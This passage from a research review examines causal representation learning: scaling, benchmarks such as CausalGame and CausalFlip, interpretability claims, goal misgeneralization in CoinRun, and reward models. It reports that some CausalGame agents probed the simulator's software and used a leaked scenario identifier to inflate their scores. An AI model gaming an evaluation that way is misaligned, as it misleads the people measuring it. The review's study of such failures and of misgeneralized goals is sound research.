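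Brouillard and co-authors checked their identifiability result on simulated data, where the regions and connections are known, and applied the method to real climate data. *Causal Climate Emulation with Bayesian Filtering* (2025), by Hickman and others, builds on this approach to imitate climate models with less computation. Its tests used synthetic data and the output of two widely used climate models. Climate model output is a demanding test of whether the emulator reproduces realistic behavior over time, but it is less useful for checking the latent variables, because a climate model computes physical quantities at grid points and has no separate variable for El Niño.

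### Checking the latent variables themselves

For gene programs, the available checks mostly compare results with what biologists already believe. Zhang and colleagues started with 105 latent variables and reduced the number until every variable was the target of at least one perturbation, which left seven. They then trained the model several times and kept the graph with the fewest arrows. As support, they cite two relations that Norman and co-authors had validated, from the gene DUSP9 to MAPK1 and from DUSP9 to ETS2. Because the model assigned MAPK1 and ETS2 to the same latent variable, the two relations confirm only one arrow in a graph that can have up to 21.

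In the real data, sVAE+ inferred similar latent effects for perturbations that involved the same gene or related pathways, and different effects for unrelated ones. This is encouraging, but a method that only groups similar cells might find the same pattern. Most perturbations also affected several latent variables at once, which suggests to Lopez and colleagues that the model needs more informative constraints.

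Their simulation had known latent variables, but it generated cells from a model with sparse targets and realistic count noise, much like the one sVAE+ assumes. Real cells would allow a stricter test if experimenters measured them at several times after each perturbation. A gene program targeted directly should respond before programs affected through feedback, so the order of responses would provide evidence about the causal arrows that does not depend on the model.

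## Evidence from large pretrained models

Models pretrained on large collections of cells did not beat simple baselines at predicting the effects of gene perturbations, but the case for scale is based on models trained on much broader data. Developers train large language and image models on material from across the internet, mostly to predict parts of that material, without specifying causal variables or a causal graph. If these models already work well under new conditions and predict the effects of actions, there is less reason to recover latent variables explicitly.

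### The case for scale

"Toward Causal Representation Learning," the 2021 paper that proposed the program, describes pretraining on a huge, varied corpus as one way to approximate a minimax predictor. Internet data contain many natural interventions. For example, people photograph the same kind of cup under different lamps and on different tables.

The chain V1 → Y → V2 shows how this could work. On undisturbed data, least squares predicts Y as (V1 + V2)/2. Suppose that in half of the training data something sets V2 at random, with mean 0 and variance 100. Least squares on the pooled data then gives about 0.995·V1 + 0.01·V2, even without labels for the two halves. If someone later sets V2 to 10, the mean squared error of this second rule is about 1.01, compared with 26.25 for the first. If the variance in the disturbed half is only 3, the weights are 0.91 and 0.18 and the error is 4.3. The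 benefit of diverse training data therefore depends on whether it varies the right quantity, here V2, and how strongly.

Text also records experiments and their outcomes. Most people learned that smoking causes cancer by reading about it rather than by running a trial, and a language model can be trained on the same reports.

### Causal confusion as an argument against scaling

*Behavior cloning* trains a model to predict an expert's next action from recordings of the expert. Suppose a driving model's input includes a dashboard light that comes on whenever the driver brakes. Because the light predicts braking so well, the model may learn to brake in response to the light instead of to pedestrians. When the model drives, the light stays off until the model brakes, so it may fail to brake when it should. De Haan, Jayaraman and Levine (2019), in *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning*, showed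 that giving a model more information can make it perform worse for this reason, both in standard control tasks and in realistic driving. Their method finds the correct causal model through targeted interventions, either by acting in the environment or by querying the expert.

A broader argument applies the same idea to the *scaling hypothesis*, the view that more data, computing power and parameters are enough to produce general competence with simple training objectives. It has four premises:

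1. Pretraining minimizes the average prediction error on a fixed dataset.
2. The data leave out some causes, and those causes are more common in some settings than in others.
3. More data do not help unless the mix of settings matches the one in which people use the model, or the model can tell which setting it is in.
4. People use the model to make decisions, and its actions create situations that were missing from the data.

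Suppose a model predicts traffic jams from umbrella sales, without data on the weather. When umbrella sales are high, the chance of a jam is 90% if it is raining and 30% if a shop is just running a discount. The right prediction for high-sales days is therefore 78% in a city where rain explains 80% of them, and 42% in a city where it explains 20%. A model trained equally on high-sales days from both cities, without city labels, predicts 60%, which is wrong for both. If a city then uses the model to decide how to reduce traffic, it may mistakenly restrict umbrella sales.

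The conclusion is that scaled-up models will rely on correlations that stop holding when the models start to act. *Fine-tuning*, a shorter round of training on new data, might fix this or might only replace the old correlations with new ones. *Why I think scaling laws will continue to drive progress* raises the same worry and contrasts predicting a static dataset with predicting the consequences of one's own actions.

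Critics of the argument can challenge the second and third premises together, because umbrella sales are rarely a large model's only input. The surrounding text may mention floods or the city's name, and a deep network can infer the rain from these clues even if no column of the data records it.

A related reply is based on compression. Suppose rain affects ten things in each of 100 cities, and those ten things are otherwise unrelated. Storing the correlation between every pair takes 45 numbers per city, or 4,500 in all. A model with rain as a hidden yes-or-no cause needs one rainfall rate per city and two probabilities per effect, which is 120 numbers. As the data cover more cities and more effects of rain, reducing prediction error by storing these shallow patterns takes increasingly more numbers than modeling the cause.

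Like CRL, this reply assumes that the mechanisms stay the same while the rainfall rate changes. It gives a reason why large models might find causal structure, but it doesn't prove that training finds the shortest description. It also fails when a correlation is the same everywhere, because then no city has exceptions that would lengthen a description based on the shallow pattern.

The premise that language models learn only from observational data is less accurate than it used to be. Developers now also train them by reinforcement learning, in which the model acts and receives a reward, so part of the training data reflects the model's own interventions. These interventions cover only the actions and environments that developers include in training.

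The most direct recent evidence suggests that scale helps. In *Scaling Behavior Cloning Improves Causal Reasoning*, Yue, Salia and colleagues (2026) trained models to play 3D video games from more than 8,300 hours of human play. They report that causal confusion declined as the models and the dataset grew, first in a toy problem and then in the games. The models learned from recordings alone, the setting in which de Haan and colleagues had found causal confusion. The decline does not show that scale eliminates the problem, and more of the relevant causes may be visible in games than in most situations.

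### Accuracy under shift

CLIP, the pretrained network whose features were also used in the light-tunnel probes, provided the best-known evidence that broad data improve robustness. Radford et al. introduced it in 2021, training it without causal variables or environment labels, and compared it with a conventional network trained on ImageNet. Both classified 76.2% of ordinary ImageNet photographs correctly. On sketches of the same kinds of objects, CLIP classified 60.2% correctly and the conventional network 25.2%.

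But CLIP's training images came from the internet, which is full of sketches. *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (Mayilvahanan et al., 2024) sorted web images into photographs and renditions, such as drawings, and trained new CLIP models on selected styles. It concluded that training images in the same style as the test explained a significant part of CLIP's performance. Broad training data therefore helps partly because fewer test conditions are new to the model. This is valuable in practice, but it is not the generalization that causal representation learning promises.

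Pretrained networks may also contain robust features that their predictions don't use. In a standard test, networks classify birds as waterbirds or landbirds after training mostly on pictures that show each bird against its usual background. Kirichenko and co-authors found in 2022 that retraining only the last layer, on a small set of pictures in which bird and background are unrelated, made such networks much more robust. The networks already contained usable information about the bird, but ordinary training had combined it with the background, much as least squares combined V1 with V2.

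### Answers to causal questions

A language model can answer a causal question correctly because its training text states the answer. *Causal Parrots* (Zečević et al., 2023) argues that such models may repeat causal statements from their training text without being able to derive them.

The same year, Lampinen and co-authors gave a more favorable account in *Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models*. They trained agents to imitate an expert who experimented and then used the result. When the agents were later free to act, they could experiment on new combinations of variables and use causal links that never appeared in training. Passive data can therefore teach a strategy for finding causes, as long as the data include experiments and the learner can run its own afterwards.

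*CausalFlip* (Wang, Zhu and Li, 2026) introduces a benchmark on which models do badly if they match questions by wording. Each pair of questions concerns the same three events, such as umbrella sales, traffic jams and the monsoon season. One question asks whether umbrella sales cause traffic jams during the monsoon (no), and the other asks whether the monsoon causes both (yes). One question goes into the training set and the other into the test set, so a model that copies the answer to the most similar training question gets the test question wrong. Other sets of three events have a different causal structure that reverses both answers, so a model can't infer the answer from the form of the question either.

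They tested one small language model, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, on 1,000 questions for each of three causal structures. In a *confounder*, one event causes the other two. In a *chain*, the first event causes the second, which causes the third. In a *collider*, two events cause the third.

| Training on the benchmark | Confounder | Chain | Collider |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52.9% | 61.2% | 62.9% |
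| Answers only | 52.4% | 63.9% | 65.5% |
| Written reasoning steps and answers | 89.2% | 69.0% | 85.6% |
| Reasoning steps gradually dropped from the objective | 90.0% | 75.7% | 84.9% |

Wang and colleagues conclude that training on answers alone leaves the model dependent on wording, and that training on reasoning steps grounds it in causal structure. The results have other possible explanations. A model that always copied the twin's answer would score 0%, so the answers-only model, which scored 52% to 66%, did not do so consistently. The reasoning steps also describe how the three events are related, and the test question is about the same three events, so a model could answer by remembering that relation from training without being able to judge events it has not seen.

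They also placed an irrelevant passage before the reasoning steps in the training examples. Average accuracy fell by 16 points when training kept all the reasoning steps and by 9 points when it gradually dropped them. They think this suggests that the second method relies less on wording. But that method drops the earliest words from the training objective first, which here are the irrelevant passage, so it may have stopped training on the distraction.

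A test of whether current models can find causes for themselves must let them experiment. In the benchmark *CausalGame* (Chen, Chen et al., 2026), a language model designs drones by dividing protection among seven components. It can deploy up to 200 drones in at most ten batches, and it sees damage only on the drones that return. It then submits one design, which the game tests on 1,000 drones, and a report explaining the choice.

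In one family of scenarios, a working antenna emits signals that help the enemy find the drone. Suppose bad weather damages the antennas of half the drones, and 80% of those drones survive, compared with 50% of the drones whose antennas still work. About 62% of the returning drones then have damaged antennas, so the antenna seems to need protection, but protecting it perfectly would lower survival from 65% to 50%.

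The best of the 30 models, Claude Opus 4.5, reached a survival rate of 68.0%, while the best possible designs reach 78% to 85%, depending on the scenario. Only 5% to 7% of sessions earned any credit for causal reasoning in the report, and larger reasoning budgets did not consistently help. Agents often moved away from correct designs they had already found. Models newer than Opus 4.5 may do better, and a written report is an imperfect measure of what guided a design. Still, the results suggest that reading about survivorship bias is not enough for a model to recognize it reliably in its own data.

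Of the qualities that Chen and colleagues graded in the reports, only causal reasoning predicted how well success during exploration carried over to the final test. This evidence is suggestive at best, because it is a correlation across sessions and most sessions earned no credit for causal reasoning.

### Readable features and causal variables

Alternatively, pretrained models may contain causal variables but use them badly when answering. Researchers look for these variables in a model's *activations*, the numbers it computes between input and output. Probes like those in the light-tunnel study can read a concept from the activations. A *steering vector* is a direction that researchers add to the activations to change the model's behavior. A *sparse autoencoder* rewrites the activations as combinations of a few features from a long list, many of which people can name.

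Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position: Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, argue that such results often support less than researchers take from them. Their running example is a language model that refuses harmful requests:

| Finding | What it supports | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| A probe predicts refusal | The activations contain information about refusal | Whether the model uses that information |
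| Replacing some activations changes refusal | Those components can affect refusal on the tested prompts | Whether they are necessary, and whether other components can do the same |
| A sparse autoencoder finds a "refusal" feature | One sparse description of the activations contains it | Whether another description fits equally well and divides the concepts differently |
| A steering vector increases refusal | The direction gives some control | Whether it also carries other concepts, and whether it works on new prompts |

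A probe can predict a model's behavior from a quantity that does not cause it. Suppose a network computes two numbers that are equal on every ordinary prompt, and only the first determines whether the network refuses. A probe on the second number would predict refusal perfectly, but changing that number would not affect the output.

Researchers can set a model's activations directly, but this does not guarantee that they change only honesty or sentiment. A steering vector may be useful for controlling a model even if it doesn't correspond to a single variable in the model's computation.

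In a pilot survey of 186 claims from 50 papers, Joshi and colleagues found that readers could take about half of the claims to be stronger than the evidence. They inferred each claim's strength from verbs such as "encodes", which researchers may use loosely, so the count measures ambiguous wording rather than false results. The practical concern is that findings may not generalize, and they cite work in which probes failed under distribution shift, knowledge edits reverted when questions were rephrased, and steering vectors became unreliable outside the conditions they were tuned for.

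Some researchers accept this and judge interpretability methods by whether they help with a chosen test task. Joshi and colleagues reply that success on the test task is informative only if it rules out internal explanations that would pass the test but fail elsewhere. That standard is right for safety claims, though it is stricter than an exploratory study needs.

### When concepts are identifiable

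A sparse autoencoder is not guaranteed to find a unique set of features, for the same reason that passive images were not enough to identify the lamp and the car. Sparsity narrows the choice, but different sparse sets of features can fit almost equally well. People can also write convincing explanations of features in random structure, because the usual score only measures whether an explanation predicts when the feature is active.

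*Sparse shift autoencoders*, which Joshi and co-authors introduced in 2025, apply CRL to the activations of a pretrained model. They learn from pairs of texts that differ in a few unknown concepts. If the pairs vary enough, the method provably recovers the concepts that change, up to their order and scale.

Suppose a change s in sentiment and a change t in topic shift the activations by

s·a + t·b

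where a and b are fixed directions. Pairs that change only the sentiment reveal a, and pairs that change only the topic reveal b. If s and t are always equal, every shift is a multiple of a + b, and no amount of such data can separate the two. The guarantee therefore depends on which changes occur in the text.

A further difficulty with ordinary sparse autoencoders is that they assume more concepts than the activations have dimensions, whereas most CRL methods assume fewer latent variables than observed quantities (Moran and Aragam, 2026, *Towards Interpretable Deep Generative Models via Causal Representation Learning*). Suppose three concepts have the directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1). The activation (1, 1) could mean that the third concept is present or that the first two are. Sparsity favors the third because that explanation needs only one active concept, but this is wrong whenever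 the first two occur together. Most identifiability theorems exclude this case by assuming injective mixing, which means that different latent values always produce different observations.

Only some uses of a model's representations require recovering each concept separately. According to Joshi and colleagues, a linear classifier works equally well after any invertible linear mixing of the features, and steering may need only the right block of dimensions. Editing one piece of knowledge without affecting others, however, requires recovering the concepts separately.

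### Explicit, implicit and hybrid approaches

*Position: Trustworthy AI Suffers from Invariance Conflicts and Causality is the Solution* (Binkyte, Sheth and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two ways of building causal structure into a model. An explicit method represents a causal graph and trains the model to satisfy constraints derived from it. An implicit method encourages causal behavior through varied environments, sparsity penalties or altered training examples, such as a recommendation letter with "he" changed to "she". By this definition, ordinary large-scale pretraining is at most a weak implicit method, because its data are varied but nobody chose the variation for causal reasons.

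Explicit methods let researchers inspect their assumptions and trace a violation to a particular variable or arrow. They become hard to apply as the number of variables and hidden causes grows, and a wrong graph imposes the wrong constraints. Implicit methods scale with data and model size but give weaker guarantees. If all training environments share the same hidden common cause, implicit methods may learn a stable but spurious correlation.

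Binkyte and colleagues illustrate the trade-off by simulating hospital patients and predicting their readmission. Some measurements contain artifacts that differ between hospitals. A method that used the true causal graph to select its inputs did best on fairness, privacy and explainability. A method with only partial causal knowledge, trained across several hospitals, came second on these but did better in a hospital that neither method was trained on. The simulation used a single invented causal model and no pretrained network, so it shows only that using the true graph does not guarantee the best robustness.

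Hybrids keep the pretrained network and add causal structure to a small part of it. Sparse shift autoencoders do this for concepts. The retrained last layer and the light-tunnel probes do something similar for prediction, but without identifying any variables. Hybrids need much less data than training a causal model from scratch, but they cannot recover a variable that the pretrained network's activations have lost. Moran and Aragam argue for building interpretable models from the ground up instead, because explanations added afterwards may misdescribe what a network computes. They also list as an open problem how and when causal representations lead to real improvements on new distributions.

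### Accuracy, guarantees and unknown training data

For classifying the pictures users actually submit, broad pretraining has the stronger record, and no experiment covered so far shows an explicit CRL method beating a large pretrained model on ordinary images. However, high average accuracy cannot guarantee a limit on the largest error over a stated set of changes. If a model makes no errors in 10,000 independent uses, its error rate under those conditions is probably below 0.03%, but its error rate under conditions that never arose remains unknown.

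CRL can offer guarantees in principle, but only if its assumptions hold. The assumptions that each environment changed one mechanism and that the mixing was free of noise are as open to doubt as the assumption that a web-scale dataset is varied enough. CRL's advantage is that its assumptions are explicit, so people can sometimes test them. Theorems showing that sufficiently robust agents must hold causal models don't establish that deployed models hold them, because nobody has shown that deployed models are robust to the wide range of shifts these theorems require.

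Researchers cannot determine how far deployed models generalize just by observing them, because developers rarely disclose the full training data. A test that looks unusual to its designers may resemble thousands of training examples, as the sketches did for CLIP. Failures are also hard to interpret, since a model may represent the right variable but not use it. Training models on controlled data that leaves out a known kind of change gives clearer evidence, but this is expensive at the scale of the largest models.

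Newly invented tests are an easier substitute because their answers did not exist when the model was trained, but a model may still find the answers during the test. Some agents in *CausalGame* explored the simulator's software and worked out the hidden scenario from an identifier the designers had left exposed. This raised survival by an average of 18.5 percentage points in the affected trials, until Chen and colleagues fixed the leak.

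## Whether causal representations would prevent goal misgeneralization

*Goal misgeneralization* occurs when an agent stays competent in a new setting but pursues a goal other than the intended one. Researchers usually attribute it to features that were correlated in training but not in the new setting. CRL is a plausible remedy because it aims to separate such features.

### The agent that runs past the coin

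The standard example comes from Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. They trained agents on CoinRun, a video game with randomly generated levels. The agent starts on the left, must avoid enemies and obstacles, and earns a reward of 10 for reaching a coin and 0 for anything else. In the training levels, the coin was always at the right end, next to a wall. In the test levels, the coin was in a random accessible place, and the agents generally ran past it to the end of the level.

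The reward was correct throughout, and the agents were still competent enough to get through the levels. Langosco and colleagues distinguish goal misgeneralization from a loss of competence by comparing how likely it is that an agent's path through the environment came from pursuing some goal or from an arbitrary policy. Goal misgeneralization means that the reward is low but pursuit of a goal is the more likely explanation. In a small grid world, a policy that kept walking to the goal's old location had a 0.9999 probability of being goal-directed, compared with 0.07 for a policy that had memorized one route and moved at random elsewhere. This calculation quickly becomes intractable in larger environments, so in games like CoinRun researchers infer the goal from behavior.

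Placing the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels greatly reduced the problem, and more randomization reduced it further.

The agents had two parts, an actor that chooses moves and a critic that estimates future reward. Across 950 images, the coin made no discernible difference to the critic's estimate, which was highest near the end wall. Langosco and colleagues then made the wall permeable, and the actor ran through it in all 114 cases, leaving the place the critic valued most. The actor had apparently learned to go right and the critic to value the wall, so the correlated features had produced two different wrong goals even within one agent.

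### The case for using CRL

The argument that CRL would help has three premises:

1. The agent learns the wrong goal because some feature is correlated with the right one during training.
2. CRL separates the two features.
3. Once they are separate, the agent attaches its goal to the right one.

The argument does not require a causal model of everything, so one could apply CRL only to the variables that people's preferences depend on and leave the rest of the agent unchanged.

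The first premise is well supported, but correlation explains only why an agent can learn a wrong goal, not which goal it will learn. In another experiment, Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow diagonal line in a maze, then gave it a choice between a yellow gem and a red line. It went for the gem in 89% of 102 trials. *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) reproduced this preference for color and found that changing only the random seed used in training could make the agent prefer shape instead.

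Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained 298 agents to reach colored shapes in mazes and tested them on 276 pairs of objects. They analyzed the preferences of the 108 agents trained without distracting objects. A single score per object for each agent predicted which of two objects the agent would reach more often, with about 90% accuracy on held-out pairs. Shape usually mattered more than color, and a feature of the first training goal often kept its value after the agent trained on a second goal. The preferences were therefore orderly but depended on which features were easy to learn and on the order of training.

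### Can CRL separate the coin from the end of the level?

In the original training levels, the coin is always at the end of the level, so we would not expect CRL to distinguish the coin's position from the end of the level without other data, such as images of levels with the coin elsewhere.

Even with such images, the encoder has to keep information about the coin. Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, point out that the coin takes up very few pixels. Leaving it out would therefore add little to the error of an encoder trained to reconstruct the image.

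They also found signs that the ordinary CoinRun agent does not represent the coin at all. They trained two controllers to decide, at each step, whether an expert should take over from the agent. One controller received the raw image and called the expert in 11.4% of steps when the coin was visible and never when it was not. The other received only the agent's internal features and called the expert in 6.1% of steps with the coin visible and 13.4% without. It seemed to respond to ledges instead. This evidence is indirect, because a controller may fail to use information that the features contain. Langosco and colleagues also found that their agents missed the coin less often than an agent would if the coin were invisible, so the agents may not have ignored it completely.

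If the agent's features leave out the coin, a better encoder would fix that. But an agent can have information about the right goal and still pursue the wrong one. *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (2023) studied a network that Langosco and colleagues had trained to find cheese near the top-right corner of a maze. When the cheese was elsewhere, the network went to the corner in some mazes and to the cheese in others. It could apparently detect the cheese but did not reliably go to it.

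### Separate variables do not choose a goal

Suppose a perfect encoder gives the agent the coin's position C and the position of the level's end E. In every training level, C = E. A policy that heads for

w·C + (1 − w)·E

earns the full reward whatever the value of w. In a test level with the coin at 40 and the end at 100, the policy goes to the coin if w = 1 and to the end of the level if w = 0. With w = 0.5 it heads for 70, where there is nothing. The variables are perfectly separate, but the training reward does not determine w.

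The coin causes the reward and the end of the level does not, but an agent would have to learn this before its causal model could lead it to pursue the coin. In every training level, the rewards are the same as they would be if reaching the end caused them. Extra images with the coin elsewhere would help the agent represent the coin and the end separately, but without rewards they would not show which one causes the reward.

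Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) prove a general version of this point in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*. They call a training environment ambiguous between two goals if both goals have the same optimal policies under every training distribution. If the goals diverge sharply elsewhere, and the training method may return any agent that is optimal in training, then it may return one that competently pursues the wrong goal in new settings. This holds even if the agent has a correct causal model of its environment. The theorem that robust agents must learn causal models does not rule out such an agent, because it takes the agent's goal as given.

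The result shows that failure is possible, not that it is likely. Real training methods favor some policies over others, and a causal encoder might make either the coin or the end of the level easier to learn as a goal. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) adds that a better model of how the environment works can make goal misgeneralization worse in an agent that plans ahead, because the agent plans more competently towards the wrong goal. A causal model could therefore be harmful if the agent hasn't learned the right goal.

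### Data that would also fix ordinary training

In CoinRun, levels with the coin away from the end would let a learner distinguish the coin from the end of the level and, if those levels include rewards, learn which one is rewarded. But making such levels 2% of the training set was enough to fix most of the problem without CRL. If the data contain no such levels, CRL cannot solve the problem from those data either.

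In an intermediate range, informative levels exist but are too rare for ordinary training to prevent goal misgeneralization. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) measured this range in three small maze games. In the first, a mouse has to find cheese that is usually in the top-left corner. In the second, the cheese is usually on a dish. In the third, the mouse collects keys and earns rewards for opening chests. Chests outnumber keys in most training levels, so collecting keys is usually a good strategy, but keys outnumber chests in the test levels. Ordinary training needed about 10% informative levels in the first and third games and about 1% in the second.

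Ordinary training fails here because rare mistakes barely affect the average reward. Suppose the cheese is in the corner in 99% of training levels, and a mouse that always goes to the corner earns 1 when the cheese is there and 0 when it isn't. Its average reward is 0.99, and the maximum is 1. Training that stops within 0.01 of the maximum can therefore produce this mouse, even though it would earn nothing if the cheese were never in the corner.

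Abdel Sadek and colleagues propose a remedy that does not use causal variables. *Minimax regret* training trains a policy to minimize its worst-case regret, with an adversary choosing the levels. For the mouse that always goes to the corner, the adversary would choose only levels with the cheese elsewhere, which raises the regret from 0.01 to 1. They prove that a policy within ε of the minimax optimum is also within ε of the best possible average reward under any distribution of the available levels.

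Practical versions approximate this adversary by storing levels where the agent's estimated regret is high and training on them more often. A more advanced version also edits stored levels to produce similar ones. In the game with the cheese in the corner, all the regret-based methods worked when 1% of levels were informative, a tenth of the share ordinary training needed. When the more advanced version received exact regret values, it was robust in all three games at every positive share of informative levels tested, down to 0.001%.

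Exact regret is rarely available, because it requires knowing the best possible reward in each level. The realistic alternative estimates regret by comparing the agent's current reward in a level with the highest reward it has earned there. In the game with keys and chests, the agent seldom earned a high reward by chance, so the estimates were poor. The more advanced version did worse than ordinary training. The approach also assumes that designers can train on the informative levels and that the reward is correct in them. If such levels never occurred, the methods worked only when the edits could create them.

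CRL would be useful in this range only if it worked with fewer informative levels than regret-based training needs, or in settings where regret is hard to estimate. Nobody seems to have compared the two methods in this way.

### What CRL could add

CRL could use data without rewards. Suppose a developer has many recordings of levels with the coin in different places but can check only a few for the right behavior. An encoder could learn from the recordings to separate the coin from the end of the level, and the agent could then learn which one to pursue from a few levels with rewards. Ordinary reinforcement learning needs rewards in every level it learns from. This might be the best case for CRL, but it is still a hypothesis.

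Separate variables could also help an agent ask better questions. With eight candidate goals, a developer could put four in one part of a level and four in another, then ask a person which part is right. Each answer rules out half the remaining candidates, so three answers are enough. This works only if the right goal is among the candidates and the developer can move them independently. *CoinRun* (2023) also starts by learning several reward hypotheses, though it does not need a causal graph to do so.

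Current agents ask for help at the wrong time. In the experiments by Trinh and colleagues, the CoinRun agent could call an expert when it was unsure of its next move. The calls improved its results, but the agent made most of them after it had missed the coin and reached the far wall. Calling when the agent's internal features indicated an unusual observation worked better, but only about as well as calling at random times. With an encoder that had a separate variable for the coin, the agent might detect the moved coin as soon as it came into view.

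Readable variables would also make inspection easier. *Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent* (2026) describes an agent whose policy is a readable decision tree. In training, the goal was always in the top-right corner and the lava never moved. The tree showed that the agent had not learned the general task, and tests with new positions confirmed this. However, the agent got stuck in those tests, which looks more like a loss of competence than the pursuit of another goal. The method also does not include a way to get readable inputs from pixels, which CRL could help with.

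### Causal confusion in imitation and in learned rewards

Causal confusion in imitation learning is a related problem, as when a driving model learns to brake in response to its own brake light. The remedy proposed by de Haan et al. lists the possible causes separately, but the learner also needs interventions or an expert's answers to choose among them. Causal confusion is not always goal misgeneralization, because a car that fails to brake may be incompetent rather than pursuing the wrong goal.

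A similar failure can occur when a model learns the reward itself. Developers often train language models using a *reward model*, which predicts which of two responses people will prefer. *Preference Learning for AI Alignment* (Kobalczyk and van der Schaar, 2025) describes predicting preferences as a causal problem, in which latent features of the response, such as its truthfulness, determine the reward. Reward models can instead rely on features that correlate with the reward, such as length or formatting.

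They tested this on UltraFeedback, a dataset that rates responses from 0 to 5 on truthfulness and instruction following. They defined the true reward as one quarter of the truthfulness score plus three quarters of the instruction score, and trained reward models only on the resulting preferences. A response that scores 5 for truthfulness and 2 for instruction following has a true reward of 2.75, while one that scores 2 and 4 has a true reward of 3.5. A model that weights both scores equally would wrongly prefer the first response, 3.5 to 3. When the two scores usually rise and fall together, such a model rarely makes this mistake on the training data.

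| Correlation of the two scores in training | Accuracy with the same correlation | Accuracy with a negative correlation |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 69.3% | 64.5% |
| 0.3 | 68.3% | 62.0% |
| 0.6 | 67.8% | 59.7% |
| 0.9 | 67.6% | 57.8% |

The correlation in the full dataset is 0.63, so the third row is close to real conditions. Ordinary test accuracy hardly changes from row to row, so it would not reveal the problem. Something other than the correlation causes part of the drop, since accuracy falls by 4.8 points even when the scores were uncorrelated in training.

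Kobalczyk and van der Schaar also tested a causally motivated remedy on conversations that people had rated for either helpfulness or harmlessness. People who rate helpfulness tend to write different prompts from people who rate harmlessness, so a reward model may confuse the type of prompt with the rating standard. The simplest model received the standard as an extra input. A second model learned one representation of the text and used a separate output for each standard. A third added an adversary trained to predict the standard from the representation, and training penalized representations that let the adversary succeed.

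The second model handled unusual combinations of prompt and standard better than the first, and the adversary improved the results further, especially when the confounding was strong. But when the type of prompt completely determined the standard, all three models scored just below 55% on the reversed combinations, where guessing would score 50%. The causally motivated designs made better use of a few informative examples, but they still needed those examples.

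The third model is only loosely related to identifiable CRL. It removes information that predicts the standard, and Kobalczyk and van der Schaar did not show that it recovers the latent features. Better reward models also solve a different problem from the one in CoinRun, where the agent learned the wrong goal even though the reward was correct.

### Causal state abstraction for agents with given goals

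*DSAP* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to using causal structure inside an agent. Its agents are *goal-conditioned*, meaning they receive the goal as an input. The method learns a graph of which parts of the current state and which actions affect each part of the next state. It then uses the graph to filter out irrelevant parts of the state, such as a block that cannot move, and gives the policy both the filtered state and the graph.

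They tested it on a simulated robot arm under changed conditions. In the lifting task, a sphere replaced the cube from training. In the wiping task, the table had more friction. The stacking task added an immovable block and changed the shape and color of the blocks to be stacked. The table shows average success rates over ten training runs:

| Method | Lifting | Wiping | Stacking |
|---|---|---|---|
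| SAC (no causal structure) | 23.8% | 21.5% | 25.7% |
| ICIN (assumes the true graph is known) | 90.1% | 78.4% | 61.5% |
| GRADER (learns a graph) | 88.9% | 81.6% | 86.9% |
| DSAP | 94.6% | 96.9% | 89.9% |
| DSAP with a deliberately wrong graph | 77.4% | 75.6% | 81.3% |
| DSAP without state abstraction | 69.6% | 71.8% | 58.3% |

DSAP had the highest average in each task, but its lead in lifting and stacking was smaller than the standard deviation between its runs. The wrong graph lowered its success by 9 to 21 points, which is good evidence that the correct structure helped. But even with the wrong graph, DSAP did better than without abstraction, so some of the gain may come from the network's design.

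These experiments test competence, because the agent is told its goal and the score records only whether it succeeded. A robot that fails to lift the sphere may have dropped it or may have been doing something else, and the success rate does not distinguish the two. The method also assumes that the state is already divided into variables, so it does not have to find them in pixels. Wang and colleagues call this assumption the method's key limitation.

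### The missing experiment and language models

No published study appears to have given an agent an encoder with an identifiability guarantee and then measured goal misgeneralization. The causal experiments come closest to language models with the reward models, but Kobalczyk and van der Schaar scored the reward models' predictions and did not use the models to train an agent.

The ambiguity between goals extends to language models in theory. Friedl and colleagues consider a system trained to judge whether code is correct, with labels from a human engineer. Even if every training label is right, the system may learn to predict what the engineer would say instead of whether the code works. The two goals lead to different judgments only on code with errors too subtle for the engineer to find. A separate internal variable for whether the code works would not by itself make the system report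 that variable's value.

Evidence of goal misgeneralization in deployed language models is harder to interpret. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* discusses the conjecture that goal misgeneralization explains why InstructGPT, an early instruction-following model, competently answered questions about committing crimes. The paper calls this example speculative. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* still uses the coin agent to illustrate the problem.

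CoinRun would allow a simple first test of the CRL proposal. Researchers could train one agent on raw images, a second on the output of a CRL encoder, and a third on the true positions of the coin and the level's end, and vary the share of training levels with a moved coin. If the third agent needed as many of those levels as the first to learn to pursue the coin, better recovery of the variables would not solve the problem. If it needed far fewer, researchers would still need to determine whether a CRL encoder could provide the same benefit from pixels.
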